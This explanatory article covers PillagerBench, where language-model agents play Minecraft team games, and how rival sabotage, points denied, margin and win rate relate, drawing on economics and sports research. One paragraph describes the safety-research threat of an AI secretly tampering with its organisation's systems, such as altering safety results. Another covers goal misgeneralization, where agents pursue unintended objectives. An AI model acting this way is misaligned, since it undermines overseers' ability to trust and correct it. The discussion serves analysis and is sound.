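# Sabotage and score-maximisation as competing objectives for language-model agents in team games

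## The games and the agents that play them

In many team games, a side can get ahead either by scoring or by stopping the other side from scoring, and programs built on language models now play such games. In *PillagerBench*, Schipper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three language models play the same team games in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up, craft and place blocks. OpenAI's o3-mini denied its opponents the most points, but it also scored the fewest for its own team and won the smallest share of its games.

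All three models had the same rules and supporting software. Schipper and colleagues conclude that o3-mini focused on sabotage at the expense of its own score. The scores alone do not establish whether sabotage was its aim, because a model that farmed badly for any reason and also broke a lot of the other team's crops would have produced much the same numbers.

### Language-model agents and scaffolds

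A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls. A language-model agent is a program that runs the model in a loop. The program describes the current state of a task to the model, carries out the action the model writes, and then describes the new state. The prompts, memory and helper modules that programmers build around the model are called the scaffold.

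People use the word "scaffold" in different ways. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for people who build agents, distinguishes scaffolding from the harness. Scaffolding is what the model works from, such as its instructions and the descriptions of its tools. The harness is the code that calls the model, runs its actions and decides when to stop. Many products use one word for both, and this broad sense of "scaffold" is enough for the Minecraft games. Hugging Face also notes that the same model can behave very differently with other prompts, tools or memory. The o3-mini result therefore applies to the model in one particular scaffold, and in another it might have farmed more and raided less.

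### Instruction, reward, measure and objective

The word "goal" has at least four meanings, and an agent that sabotages often but rarely wins is hard to discuss without distinguishing them.

In PillagerBench, the agents' instructions include a team objective and a description of the game. The rules state the goal as beating the other team rather than collecting as many points as possible.

The reward is a number that a training algorithm uses to adjust a model's weights, the internal values that determine its output. Nobody trained a model for PillagerBench. Schipper and colleagues used existing models over the internet, namely OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded. The developers had already applied any rewards used to train them. The agents carried lessons from one game to the next as written notes, and the weights stayed the same. The paper labels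 a chart of the average lead over five games "reward difference", although that number was not used for training.

PillagerBench has four main measures of an agent's performance: the team's points, the points it denied its opponents (the "sabotage" measure), the margin between the two teams, and the win rate.

A single project can train agents on one measure and evaluate them on another. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) trains agents on a yes-or-no reward for finishing the task and uses graded scores only for evaluation. WebShop, a simulated online shop, grades each attempt from 0 to 1, and an attempt earns the reward only if the grade is exactly 1. Suppose one agent gets 0.9 every time, while another gets 1 on half its attempts and 0 on the rest. The first agent has the better average, 0.9 against 0.5, but would never receive a reward. Similarly, an agent can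 score many points in every game and still narrowly lose.

The objective is what the agent's choices in fact aim at. Nobody writes it down, so observers have to infer it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a well-known example from a video game in which an agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. In training, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level nearly always went together, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. Observers could not distinguish this objective from collecting the coin until the two no longer coincided.

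Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it for an agent trained on a reward R and then placed in a changed environment. If the agent now earns little of R, yet still acts capably and appears to optimise some other reward R′, then R is the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. An agent that moves about incompetently and earns nothing does not qualify, because its path gives no reason to credit it with a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that the failure can occur even when the designers have specified the reward correctly. The Minecraft agents fit this vocabulary only loosely, since they never trained on a reward for these games. They had an instruction, so their behaviour has to be compared with that instead.

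Inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour is hard even in settings much simpler than team games. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for attributing goals to agents, and that an agent that keeps failing may lack ability rather than have a different goal. They had a language-model agent walk across a small grid to a goal square, and some of the grids contained a key but no door. In runs on those grids, the agent reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it also picked up the useless key 17% of the time, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. The success rate alone would not have revealed this detour. The system prompt explained what keys and doors were, so its wording may have drawn the agent to the key as much as any tendency in the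 model did.

### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Schipper and colleagues model their team games as zero-sum by taking the difference in points as each team's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. For teams A and B with points P_A and P_B, the utilities are U_A = P_A − P_B and U_B = P_B − P_A, which always add up to zero. The points themselves are not zero-sum, since both teams gain points if both have a good harvest. Because utility depends on the difference, reducing the rival's points by one is worth exactly as much as scoring one, so sabotage is consistent with a team's goal. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies have a definite value, provided that the players may choose among their strategies at random. Here, that value is the largest average lead that A can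 guarantee itself whatever B does, which equals the smallest average lead to which B can hold A.

### PillagerBench

PillagerBench, released in September 2025, is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. According to its code repository, aialt's *PillagerBench*, it is Olivier Schipper's Master's thesis and was published at the IEEE Conference on Games. The code is freely available. Language models also play in newer competitive team benchmarks such as *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026).

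In each PillagerBench game, two teams of two agents compete for two minutes. The red team's characters are Ryn and Raze, and the blue team's are Byte and Blink. One system controls both characters on a team. There are two scenarios, Mushroom War and Dash and Dine, each with five scripted opponents. In a typical full run, the system plays five games in a row against every opponent. Schipper and colleagues did three full runs, for a total of 150 games.

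The agents receive text instead of a view of the screen. The text lists chat messages, nearby blocks and creatures, and the agent's inventory, health and position. To act, the model writes JavaScript, which a software library called Mineflayer turns into movements of a Minecraft character. Ready-made functions cover common actions, such as mining a block, placing an item or signalling to a teammate. One function, available in both scenarios, lets agents attack other players as well as animals.

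A system can read the scenario description and write its first script before the clock starts. After that, thinking uses up playing time. If a script fails mid-game, the character stands idle until the model has written another, and a slow model can lose a good part of its two minutes that way. Sabotage also takes time away from scoring, because a character can't harvest at home while it is breaking things on the far side of the arena.

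The opponents are scripts that do not adapt to the other team, so von Neumann's guarantee against a clever adversary matters less here than it would between two adaptive teams. The best strategy against a given script is the one that produces the largest lead over it, which may involve a lot of sabotage or none. One of the opponents, *do_nothing*, only waits. Schipper and colleagues used it to measure what each scripted team scores when nobody interferes.

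### Mushroom War

Each team in Mushroom War has its own area with three small mushrooms and three patches of slime. Each mushroom and each patch consists of four blocks, so a team starts with twelve blocks of each kind. Breaking a mushroom block yields between zero and two mushrooms, each worth one point. The team with more points after two minutes wins.

Slime limits the harvest because mushroom blocks grow back only while seven or fewer slime blocks remain in the team's area. A team therefore has to clear at least five of its twelve slime blocks before any mushrooms regrow, and then has to keep clearing, because slime grows back too. Both kinds of block reappear after a random delay. Schipper and colleagues designed the scenario to test how agents divide up work, since two agents who break different blocks get twice as much done as two who go for the same one.

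An agent can also enter the rival team's area and break the mushroom blocks so that the rival cannot harvest them, or place slime blocks so that fewer mushrooms regrow. Neither action directly earns points for the agent's team, because only mushrooms from a team's own area count towards its score. Breaking the blocks can even help the rival team, which may pick up the mushrooms that fall.

Four of the scripted opponents cover every combination of two ways to sabotage the other team, breaking mushrooms and placing slime. *Aggressive* does both, *balanced* only breaks mushrooms, *slimy* only places slime, and *passive* does neither. All four also farm at home, with one character dealing with slime and the other harvesting.

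### Dash and Dine

Dash and Dine is a cooking contest in a shared arena. The arena has eight small farms with different crops, some chickens, a cow, crafting tables and three furnaces with fuel. The agents gather ingredients, make food and hand it to a character who acts as their team's server. Each item earns points according to its saturation, Minecraft's measure of how well a food keeps hunger away, so an elaborate dish like pumpkin pie is worth more than a simple one. Again, the team with more points at the end wins.

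A team can score with only the first three types of food it hands in, so an agent's early choices commit the team for the rest of the game. Agents can take simple foods such as sweet berries straight from the bush to the server. Baked potatoes need ten seconds each in a furnace, and cake needs wheat, eggs, milk and sugar cane. Crops regrow very quickly in this arena, but most need replanting.

Either team can destroy a crop that the other relies on, or replace it with a different one. Unlike in Mushroom War, one action can both hurt the rival and feed the agent's own team, so it is hard to tell from the action alone whether the agent was sabotaging or farming. Three of the four scripted opponents replace crops. *berries* digs up potatoes and beetroots and plants sweet berry bushes, which it harvests. *potato_cookie* replaces berry bushes with potatoes, and carrots with wheat for its cookies.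 *cake_beetroot* replaces melon and pumpkin stems with beetroots for its soup. The fourth, *melon_pumpkin*, does not sabotage.

### TactiCrafter

Schipper and colleagues built the TactiCrafter scaffold for these games. It has four parts, each of which prompts a language model.

| Part | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics module | Team name, team objective, description of the scenario and the causal graph; after the first game also the previous events and tactics, and the opponent model's summary | A plan of at most six lines in plain language, with jobs for each player by name |
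| Causal model | Description of the scenario and the available functions; after each game also the chat messages and inventories of its own team | The causal graph: a list of actions, with the items each one needs and the items it yields |
| Opponent model | Opposing team's name and objective, description of the scenario, the causal graph, its own previous guess and the opposing team's chat messages | A summary of the opponents' tactics, which starts out as "unknown" |
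| Base agents, one per player | The tactics, the team objective, the scenario, the available functions, and the code, errors, events and criticism from the previous attempt | JavaScript for the player's character |

PillagerBench automatically posts a chat message to both teams whenever an agent uses one of the ready-made functions, so the opponent model can work from chat. This includes when an agent uses such a function to break the rival's mushrooms.

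The causal graph records only changes in a team's own inventory, so it can miss the effects of sabotage. After twenty games of TactiCrafter against itself, the graph for Mushroom War correctly listed mining a mushroom block as an action that yields mushrooms. It listed placing a slime block as an action that uses up slime and has no effect. Slime harms a rival's harvest, but the graph cannot show this because the harm occurs outside anyone's inventory. An agent planning such a raid has to rely on the scenario description or the record of earlier games.

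In TactiCrafter, which also does not calculate a best move, the tactics module turns the team objective into a plan, and each base agent turns its share of the plan into code. A second prompt is then used to critique the result, largely on whether the agent followed the tactics. If the plan sends Raze to destroy berry bushes, Raze has done its job by destroying them, even if the raid was not worth the time. The listed inputs do not include the score as a separate item, though the chat log may contain it.

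When Schipper and colleagues compared language models, they changed the model in all four parts of the agent at once. The agent that raided the other team's farms using o3-mini also used o3-mini to write the plan, guess the opponents' tactics and criticise its own play, so its tendency to sabotage could have come from any of the four parts.

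## What counts as sabotage and how it is measured

A team's "sabotage" score in PillagerBench is how many fewer points its opponents score against it than against a team that does nothing. Economists, who began to model sabotage in the 1980s, use the word for something a competitor does. Acts of sabotage and lower opponent scores often coincide, but a team can hurt its rivals by accident or try to hurt them and fail.

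### Definitions from economics

In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) studied firms that pay workers according to how they compare with their colleagues. In such a firm, a worker can get ahead by producing more or by making a colleague produce less. He defined sabotage as any costly action by a worker that harms a colleague's output, and argued that smaller pay differences reduce uncooperative behaviour.

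*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic research, defines sabotage as a "deliberate and costly act of damaging a rival's likelihood of winning the contest". A contest is any situation in which competitors spend time, money or effort trying to win a prize and cannot recover what they spend. The survey distinguishes sabotage from "effort", which is spending that improves a competitor's own chances.

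Both definitions include a cost. In a workplace, this may include the work of doing the damage and hiding it, and the punishment if someone finds out. PillagerBench permits raids, so a raiding team mainly loses time it could have spent farming.

Only the 2015 definition requires the act to be deliberate. A character who digs up a rival's crop by mistake, and loses time doing so, fits Lazear's wording but not Chowdhury and Gürtler's. However, Chowdhury and Gürtler do not seem to require a reasoned plan. One of their examples is the satin bowerbird, whose males destroy each other's bowers, the decorated structures that females use to judge mates. If this counts as deliberate, it is probably enough that the behaviour targets a rival and helps to beat it. That looser standard is easier to apply to a language-model agent because it does not depend on what goes on inside the model.

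### Punishment, nastiness, risk-taking and cheating

Chowdhury and Gürtler separate sabotage from several similar kinds of behaviour. Their main test is whether someone harms another person for a material benefit.

People who punish others are usually reacting to a broken norm or unfair treatment, and often expect to gain nothing from it. These features no longer distinguish punishment from sabotage when the punisher also controls the norm. Burma's military junta presented its detention of Aung San Suu Kyi as punishment, but Chowdhury and Gürtler regard it as sabotage of a political rival, whose party had won 59% of the vote in 1990.

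Economists have studied nastiness, meaning harm without any prospect of gain, in the laboratory. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put people in anonymous groups of four. Bets and arbitrary gifts left the members with unequal amounts of money. Each person could then pay between 2 and 25 pence to destroy, or "burn", each pound of the others' money. Nobody could earn anything by doing so, as the experimenters often repeated aloud, yet 62.5% of the participants burned money. Many of them seemed to care whether the others deserved what they had, so fairness may explain part of the result.

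*The pleasure of being nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2009) introduced a simpler version, the joy-of-destruction game. Two players each receive some money and decide at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. Destruction was free in this experiment. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of this research, reports that players destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions when the victim was sure to find out, and in nearly 40% when a random draw could also destroy the money, so that the culprit could blame chance.

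Jeon and Mago write the possible motives as one formula. Let d_i be 1 if player i destroys player j's money and 0 otherwise. Player i's utility is then

U_i = π_i + s(π_i, π_j) + α_i d_i + β_i δ_i d_i + r_i(d_j) d_i

Here π_i is the money player i ends up with, after paying any cost of destruction and suffering any damage from j. The function s describes how i feels about the difference between the two players' payoffs. The α term is the pleasure of destroying something, whatever the amount, while the β term grows with the damage done, δ_i. The last term is retaliation, which depends on what j has done or what i expects j to do. Unlike in a contest with a prize, destroying j's money never increases π_i.

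Retaliation is a major motive for sabotage. *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite* (Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová, 2025) had 300 students make several decisions about burning a partner's money. The students played the usual game, stated what they would do if the partner did or did not burn, and could also burn the money of a richer partner who had no move. About 45% never burned, and another 45% burned only in response to a partner who burned. Only 1.7% burned every time, as a spiteful person would, and 6% acted as if they wanted to even out the payoffs. Burners with different motives made the same choice in the usual game, so the experimenters could only distinguish those motives by changing the situation.

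PillagerBench allows a rough comparison between retaliatory and unprovoked sabotage. An agent that raids *aggressive*, the Mushroom War script that breaks mushrooms and places slime, may be retaliating. An agent that raids *passive*, which only farms, has nothing to retaliate against, although it might still expect an attack.

The test of material benefit has to be adapted for Minecraft because the agents earn no money. The closest equivalent is winning the game. Damaging a rival in order to win therefore counts as sabotage in PillagerBench. Someone who burns a partner's money just to end up richer than the partner is being nasty, because no prize depends on the ranking. An agent may play the same way for either reason.

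The other two distinctions, from risk-taking and from cheating, are easier to apply. Risk-taking does not need a victim. A team that commits to cake, which takes four ingredients, is taking a risk without touching anyone else's crops. Cheating often means improving one's own performance illegally, for instance with drugs. An act can be both cheating and sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of Sonny Liston, who allegedly boxed Muhammad Ali with a banned substance on his gloves that irritated Ali's eyes. Destroying the other team's crops in Dash and Dine is sabotage but not cheating, because the rules allow it.

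### Other uses of the word

Sabotage usually targets a rival, but people sometimes have reason to sabotage their own side. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025) uses as its main example a competition between regions to host an airport. Some residents want the jobs, but others dread the noise and work to make their own region lose. Baik and Lee weight this hindering effort by its effectiveness and subtract it from the region's constructive effort. In equilibrium, no resident exerts both kinds of effort. Depending on the model's parameters, the only active resident in each region is either the one who values the airport most or the one who dislikes it most.

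The two characters on a PillagerBench team share one controlling system and one objective, so their interests don't conflict. A character that ruins its own team's harvest has most likely made a mistake.

AI developers also use "sabotage" for an AI system undermining the people who run it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, about the model Claude Opus 4.6, applies the word to a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, for example by altering the results of safety research. This definition involves no contest, and the tampering may be inadvertent. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report calls the same threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings", according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). A Minecraft agent that destroys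 a rival's berry bushes does not commit sabotage in this sense, because it is playing the game its operators gave it.

### The formula for points denied

Schipper and colleagues calculate the sabotage score S, or points denied, as

S = σ − (B₁ + B₂ + … + B_N) / N

where B₁ to B_N are the opposing team's scores in N games against the team under test. The baseline σ is the same opponent's average score against *do_nothing*. Schipper and colleagues worked out the baselines in advance by running each pairing of scripts for twenty games.

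If *berries*, the script that harvests sweet berries, averages 20 points against *do_nothing* and 17 against a tested team, the tested team's S is 3. If *berries* averages 22 points against the tested team, S is −2, meaning the opponent did better than it would have if left alone. Schipper and colleagues divide all Dash and Dine points by ten to match the scale of Mushroom War, so an S of 3 in Dash and Dine represents 30 points in the game.

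The berry bushes in Dash and Dine are closer to the blue team's side. This favours the opponent, which plays blue in both the baseline games and the test. Comparing the test with the baseline largely cancels out this advantage, which makes the score fairer.

However, the formula contains only the opponent's scores, so it doesn't measure what the tested team did, why it did it, or what it gave up. A team that sacrificed ten of its own points to deny the opponent three would have the same S as one that denied three without giving up any. Competition for the same crops and luck with random yields and regrowth also affect S.

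Even a team that only farms could get a positive S, depending on how the opposing script divides its time. The *balanced* script, for example, breaks the rival's mushrooms. Against *do_nothing* it soon runs out of targets, because nobody clears the slime on that side and the mushrooms do not regrow. A team that farms well keeps its slime low and its mushrooms growing, which gives *balanced* more to break. If *balanced* then spends more time on raids, it harvests less at home and its score drops. That drop would be counted as sabotage by the farming team, even though its characters never left their own area.

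### Hard cases

Some of the clearest examples come from games in which TactiCrafter played against a copy of itself. S is not available for these games because there is no *do_nothing* baseline with TactiCrafter as the opponent, but the description of each game gives some indication of whether the damage set the other team back.

In the fifth game of a Dash and Dine series, both blue characters, Blink and Byte, dug up potatoes without replanting them, which effectively destroyed the crop. Blink was there because a programming error made it look for sweet berries in its own inventory instead of in the arena, and it found none. The blue team wanted to hand the potatoes in, and Schipper and colleagues treat the failure to replant as a mistake. It was neither sabotage nor attempted sabotage. It probably denied the red team few points, since red was relying on berries, carrots and melons and won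 by 26 points. Against *potato_cookie*, a script that bakes potatoes, the same mistake could have denied the opponent many points and produced a high S.

Replanting can be harder to classify. Schipper and colleagues list the replacement of other crops with sweet berry bushes among the sabotages of *berries*, but they also cite the extra bushes as one reason *berries* scored the most points of the Dash and Dine scripts. Replanting removes a crop that a rival may need, which can deny the rival points. If a language-model agent replaced potatoes with berry bushes, its intention would be unclear, since it might want to get rid of the potatoes or just need the space. It would help to know whether the agent also digs up crops that the other team never uses, or leaves a rival's potatoes alone when there is free soil nearby.

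In the seventeenth game, the red team planned for Raze to make bread and then destroy all the potatoes and sugar cane. Raze destroyed the crops, but Byte, on the blue team, had already picked all the potatoes it needed and delivered eight baked ones, while Blink harvested sweet berries undisturbed. Blue finished 18 points ahead. There is good evidence that red intended the destruction to hurt blue, but it denied blue few points, if any. Red's next plan supports this reading, because it was for Raze to destroy the sweet berry bushes that blue had used in the previous game.

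Sabotage can also help its victim, as when *aggressive* or *balanced* breaks a mushroom block and a rival character picks up what falls out. The act still occurred, and it was clearly intended as sabotage because Schipper and colleagues programmed it that way. The points denied are the harvests that the raid prevented minus the mushrooms it gave away. Overall, the scripts that break mushrooms still had high sabotage scores on this measure, although they scored few points for their own teams.

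The characters in *do_nothing* neither act nor intend anything. S for this team should be about zero because the baseline is the opponent's average against this same team, so only chance variation between batches of games could produce a difference. Schipper and colleagues nevertheless mention a negative sabotage score for *do_nothing* in Mushroom War, as well as some points for a team that never harvests. They explain both by the mushrooms that raiders drop.

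This explains the points, because a mushroom can land beside a character who is standing still. The negative S makes sense if it belongs to the team playing against *do_nothing*. Two idle teams presumably score nothing, so the baseline for *do_nothing* as an opponent would be zero. On this reading, a raider that accidentally gives *do_nothing* two mushrooms would get an S of −2.

### Measuring the acts themselves

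Researchers usually have little direct data on sabotage because people seldom record it. Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies outside sport, where officials write down offences. Balafoutas and colleagues (2012) studied judo world championships using *shido*, a category of penalised actions meant to hinder an opponent's attack. Lower-ranked fighters used them more, and they were more common against higher-ranked opponents. Brown and Chowdhury (2014) counted incidents in British horse races in which jockeys bumped or blocked other horses. These studies measure acts, but they miss any sabotage that is legal or that officials overlook.

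PillagerBench has a more complete record. A researcher could use its automatic chat messages to count how often each team breaks mushrooms, places slime or destroys crops. Breaking a mushroom block is farming in a team's own area but sabotage in the rival's, so each message has to be matched with the character's position. Code that calls the Mineflayer library directly may not produce a message. TactiCrafter deletes repeated sequences of chat messages from its logs to save money, which shortens them by 28%. A researcher would have to count raids from the full log, because an agent that broke the same mushrooms repeatedly might otherwise appear to have done so once.

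Another measure is the time characters spend in the rival's area. It would show part of what a team gives up to raid, which S does not measure. The benchmark records a character's position after each action, so a researcher could estimate this time from successive records. The measure would work in Mushroom War but not in Dash and Dine, where the teams share an arena. Characters may also spend some of the time idle after a script fails.

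TactiCrafter's written tactics are the best evidence of intention, because a reader can mark the instructions to destroy or block something. Schipper and colleagues suggest removing sabotage from the plan when TactiCrafter faces an unfamiliar opponent, since it cannot yet predict which kinds will work. Playing the same opponent with and without the sabotage instructions would give a better estimate of how many points the sabotage itself denied.

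A plan still has to be checked against the action log, because an agent may not follow it. In the fifth game of the Dash and Dine series, the blue team planned to harvest sweet berries, but Blink went to dig up potatoes instead.

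## How points, sabotage, margin and winning are related

In PillagerBench, a team's average lead depends on only three numbers: the points it scores, the points it denies its opponents, and the points those opponents would score if nobody interfered. The win rate is less closely tied to these numbers, because a one-point win counts as much as a thirty-point win.

### The formulas

Suppose the tested team scores A₁ to A_N in N games, and its opponents score B₁ to B_N in the same games. Schipper and colleagues calculate the team's points (P), margin (D) and win rate (W) as follows:

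P = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N

D = [(A₁ − B₁) + (A₂ − B₂) + … + (A_N − B_N)] / N

W = (games won + ½ × games drawn) / N

The margin is therefore P minus the opponents' average score. Points denied (S) is the baseline σ minus that same average, so the opponents' average score equals σ − S. Putting this into the formula for the margin gives

D = P − (σ − S) = P + S − σ

If a team plays several opponents equally often, σ is the average of their baselines. The tested team cannot change σ, because it comes from earlier games against *do_nothing*. The systems' published averages imply a σ of about 15.6 to 15.9, so a team that denied its opponents no points would need to score nearly 16 points a game to break even.

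P and S have equal weight in the formula, so an agent that denies two more points than another but scores five fewer has a margin three points lower.

When a single action changes both teams' scores, the effects on the margin add up. If replacing a potato plant with a berry bush earns a team two points and lowers the rival's score by three, the team's margin improves by five.

### Dividing the time between harvesting and sabotage

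Points scored and points denied count equally toward the margin, so a team that wants the largest margin should spend each moment on whichever activity adds more. The better activity usually changes during the game because both tend to become less productive. Teams collect the easiest mushrooms first, and raiders eventually run out of things to break.

In a simplified example, a team divides its two minutes into six 20-second blocks. Successive blocks of harvesting yield 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Successive blocks of sabotage deny the rival 3.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 points. The rival scores 16 points without sabotage. The team's two characters always do the same thing, and the order of the blocks does not matter.

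| Blocks of harvesting | Blocks of sabotage | Own points | Points denied | Rival's points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 16 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 15 | 3.5 | 12.5 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 5 | 11 | +3 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 5.5 | 10.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 10.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | −5.5 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 5.5 | 10.5 | −10.5 |

A team that only harvests loses 15 to 16. A team with four blocks of harvesting and two of sabotage wins 14 to 11, the best margin available. A team that only sabotages loses 0 to 10.5.

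The best plan neither scores the most points nor denies the most. Pure harvesting scores one point more, and pure sabotage denies half a point more. An agent could therefore have the highest sabotage score in a comparison and the worst margin. The score-maximiser's sixth block of harvesting yields nothing. If it spends that block on a raid instead, it still scores 15 and now wins by 2.5, but a strict score-maximiser has no reason to prefer the raid to standing still.

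The best plan consists of the six most productive blocks, which are worth 5, 4, 3.5, 3, 2 and 1.5 points. Replacing the last block of harvesting with a third block of sabotage would lose 2 points and gain 0.5. Replacing the second block of sabotage with more harvesting would lose 1.5 and gain 1. If the team could divide its time more finely, it would keep shifting time until both activities had the same marginal return, which is the gain from the last unit of time spent.

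In the best plan, harvesting brings an average of 3.5 points per block and sabotage only 2.5, but this doesn't mean that the team should harvest more. Skinner and Goldman (2015) make the same point about choosing between shots in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball*. In their example, a team's three-point shots from the corner become less effective as it takes more of them, because the defence learns to expect them. If corner shots make up a fraction f of all its shots, each brings 2(1 − f) points on average, while every other option always brings 1 point.

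The team's average per possession is then 2f(1 − f) + (1 − f), or 1 + f − 2f². This is highest when 1 − 4f = 0, so the team should take a quarter of its shots from the corner. Those shots average 1.5 points each, 50% more than the alternatives, but taking more of them would lower the team's score. If the team took corner shots until both kinds of shot had the same average, it would take half its shots from the corner and score 1 point per possession, the same as if it never shot from the corner.

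Skinner and Goldman deal mainly with attack. They expect the same reasoning to work for defence but note that nobody has studied in enough depth how the returns to defending fall with use. The same gap exists for sabotage in Minecraft. PillagerBench's whole-game averages don't show whether one more raid would have been worthwhile.

An agent that follows the marginal rule can also go wrong if an activity takes time to have any effect. Suppose the team in the example spends its whole first block of sabotage walking to the rival's area, so that successive blocks deny 0, 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5 points. One block of sabotage then achieves nothing, but two blocks turn a loss by 1 into a win by 1.5. An agent that tried a short raid and saw no benefit might give up too soon.

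The right amount of sabotage also depends on the opponent. A *do_nothing* rival would score about zero even without sabotage, so the team should spend all its time harvesting.

### Margin and the chance of winning

A team wins a game if its final margin is above zero, and a larger margin does not raise its win rate. An agent that wins one game by 30 points and loses nine by 2 has an average margin of +1.2 but a win rate of only 10%. Another that wins nine games by 1 point and loses one by 20 has an average margin of −1.1 and a win rate of 90%. In one Mushroom War test in PillagerBench, TactiCrafter's margin was about four points better against a familiar opponent than against an unfamiliar one, but it won a third of its games against each.

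The chance of winning depends on both the average margin and how much the margin varies. Skinner and Goldman illustrate this with a contest in which two friends take ten shots each. One of them can shoot from the free-throw line, where a basket is worth 2 points in this contest and 60% of shots go in, or from further away, where a basket is worth 3 points and 40% go in. Either choice brings 12 points on average, but the total from long shots varies more, with a standard deviation of about 4.65 points compared with 3.1.

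If the other friend is certain to score 15, the shooter needs an unusually good result and should take the long shots. These give a 27% chance of winning, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 17% for free throws. If the friend is certain to score only 8, free throws are better, with an 89% chance compared with 83% for long shots. The shooter's average score is the same in all four cases.

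When a game consists of many independent scoring events, the final margin roughly follows a bell curve. The chance of winning then depends on a single number:

Z = expected margin / standard deviation of the margin

A team wins half its games when Z is 0, about 69% when Z is 0.5, and about 84% when Z is 1. A team that expects to win can raise Z by increasing its expected margin or by making the result more predictable. A team that expects to lose has a negative Z, and it can bring Z closer to zero by making the result less predictable.

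This can change the best plan in the six-block example. The effect of a raid is often unpredictable, since the rival may already have picked the crop that the raider came to destroy. Suppose two blocks of sabotage give an expected margin of 3 points with a standard deviation of 6, while one block gives an expected margin of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 4. Z is then 0.5 for two blocks and 0.625 for one, so the team would win about 69% of its games with two blocks and 73% with one, even though one block gives a smaller expected margin.

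A weaker team might do the opposite. If steady harvesting leads to an expected loss of 3 points with a standard deviation of 4, the team wins about 23% of the time. A risky raid with a standard deviation of 8 would raise its chance of winning to about 33%, even if the expected loss grew to 3.5 points.

Over a long game, margin and winning mostly favour the same plan. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, points out that the expected margin grows in proportion to the number of plays, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. A small advantage per play therefore becomes hard to overturn as the number of plays increases. A two-minute Minecraft game, with perhaps fifteen points per side, is short enough for luck to matter.

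### Protecting a lead

A team that is ahead can benefit from stopping both sides from scoring, even if this reduces both teams' scores equally. Suppose a team leads 12 to 10 near the end of a game. If both teams keep harvesting, each independently has an even chance of scoring 4 more points or none. The leading team loses only if it scores nothing and its rival scores 4, which happens a quarter of the time. It therefore wins 75% of the time, and its expected final margin is 2 points.

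Now suppose the leading team uses its remaining time to destroy everything the rival could harvest, so that neither side scores again. It gives up an expected 2 points and denies the rival an expected 2. The expected margin is still 2, but the team wins every time.

The raid can improve the leading team's chance of winning even if it reduces the expected margin. If the rival still has an even chance of scoring 1 more point after the raid, the expected result is 12 to 10.5. The expected margin falls from 2 to 1.5, but the leading team cannot lose. An agent that maximised its margin would therefore keep harvesting, while one that maximised its chance of winning would raid.

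The same raid would eliminate the trailing team's chance of winning. At 10 to 12, that chance is 25% if both sides keep harvesting and zero if both stop.

Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015), in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, worked out how safe a lead is, treating the difference between two evenly matched teams' scores as a random walk. If a team leads by L points with time τ remaining, the probability that its rival never draws level is

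Q = erf( L / √(4cτ) )

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. The constant c measures how quickly the score difference fluctuates, and is larger when teams score often or score many points at a time. In professional basketball, a 10-point lead is 90% safe with 7.87 minutes left, and an 18-point lead is 90% safe at half-time.

The formula uses the time left and the rate of scoring only as a product, so slowing the game down has the same effect as shortening it. If both basketball teams scored a quarter as often, the 10-point lead would be 90% safe with more than 31 minutes left. When Clauset and colleagues tested the formula on data from roughly 40,000 games, it fitted basketball and hockey well, but small leads in American football were safer than it predicted, possibly because the teams were less evenly matched. Nobody seems to have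 tested the formula on Minecraft games, where a raid can also change which side scores faster.

Skinner considers a basketball team that makes 50% of its shots against an opponent that makes 55%. The team can slow the game by using all 24 seconds of each possession instead of 16. Slowing the game helps when the team is ahead. It can even help when the team is slightly behind with plenty of time left, because the stronger opponent has fewer possessions in which to use its advantage. A weaker Minecraft team might have a similar reason to disrupt both sides' farming early in a game.

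Protecting a lead can also mean letting the rival score. Skinner gives the example of a leading team that can either let its opponent have 1 point or give it an even chance of 2. The opponent scores 1 point on average either way, but conceding the single point is safer because it makes a comeback less likely. In another example, the leading team deliberately fouls its opponents so that they take free throws. This raises their expected score from 1 point per possession to 1.1, but it still improves the leading team's chance of winning if the lead is large enough and little time remains. A good strategy for winning can therefore deny the opponent fewer points.

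Football teams also protect their leads. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that after professional football leagues increased the reward for winning a match, teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored fewer goals and allowed their opponents fewer attempts to score.

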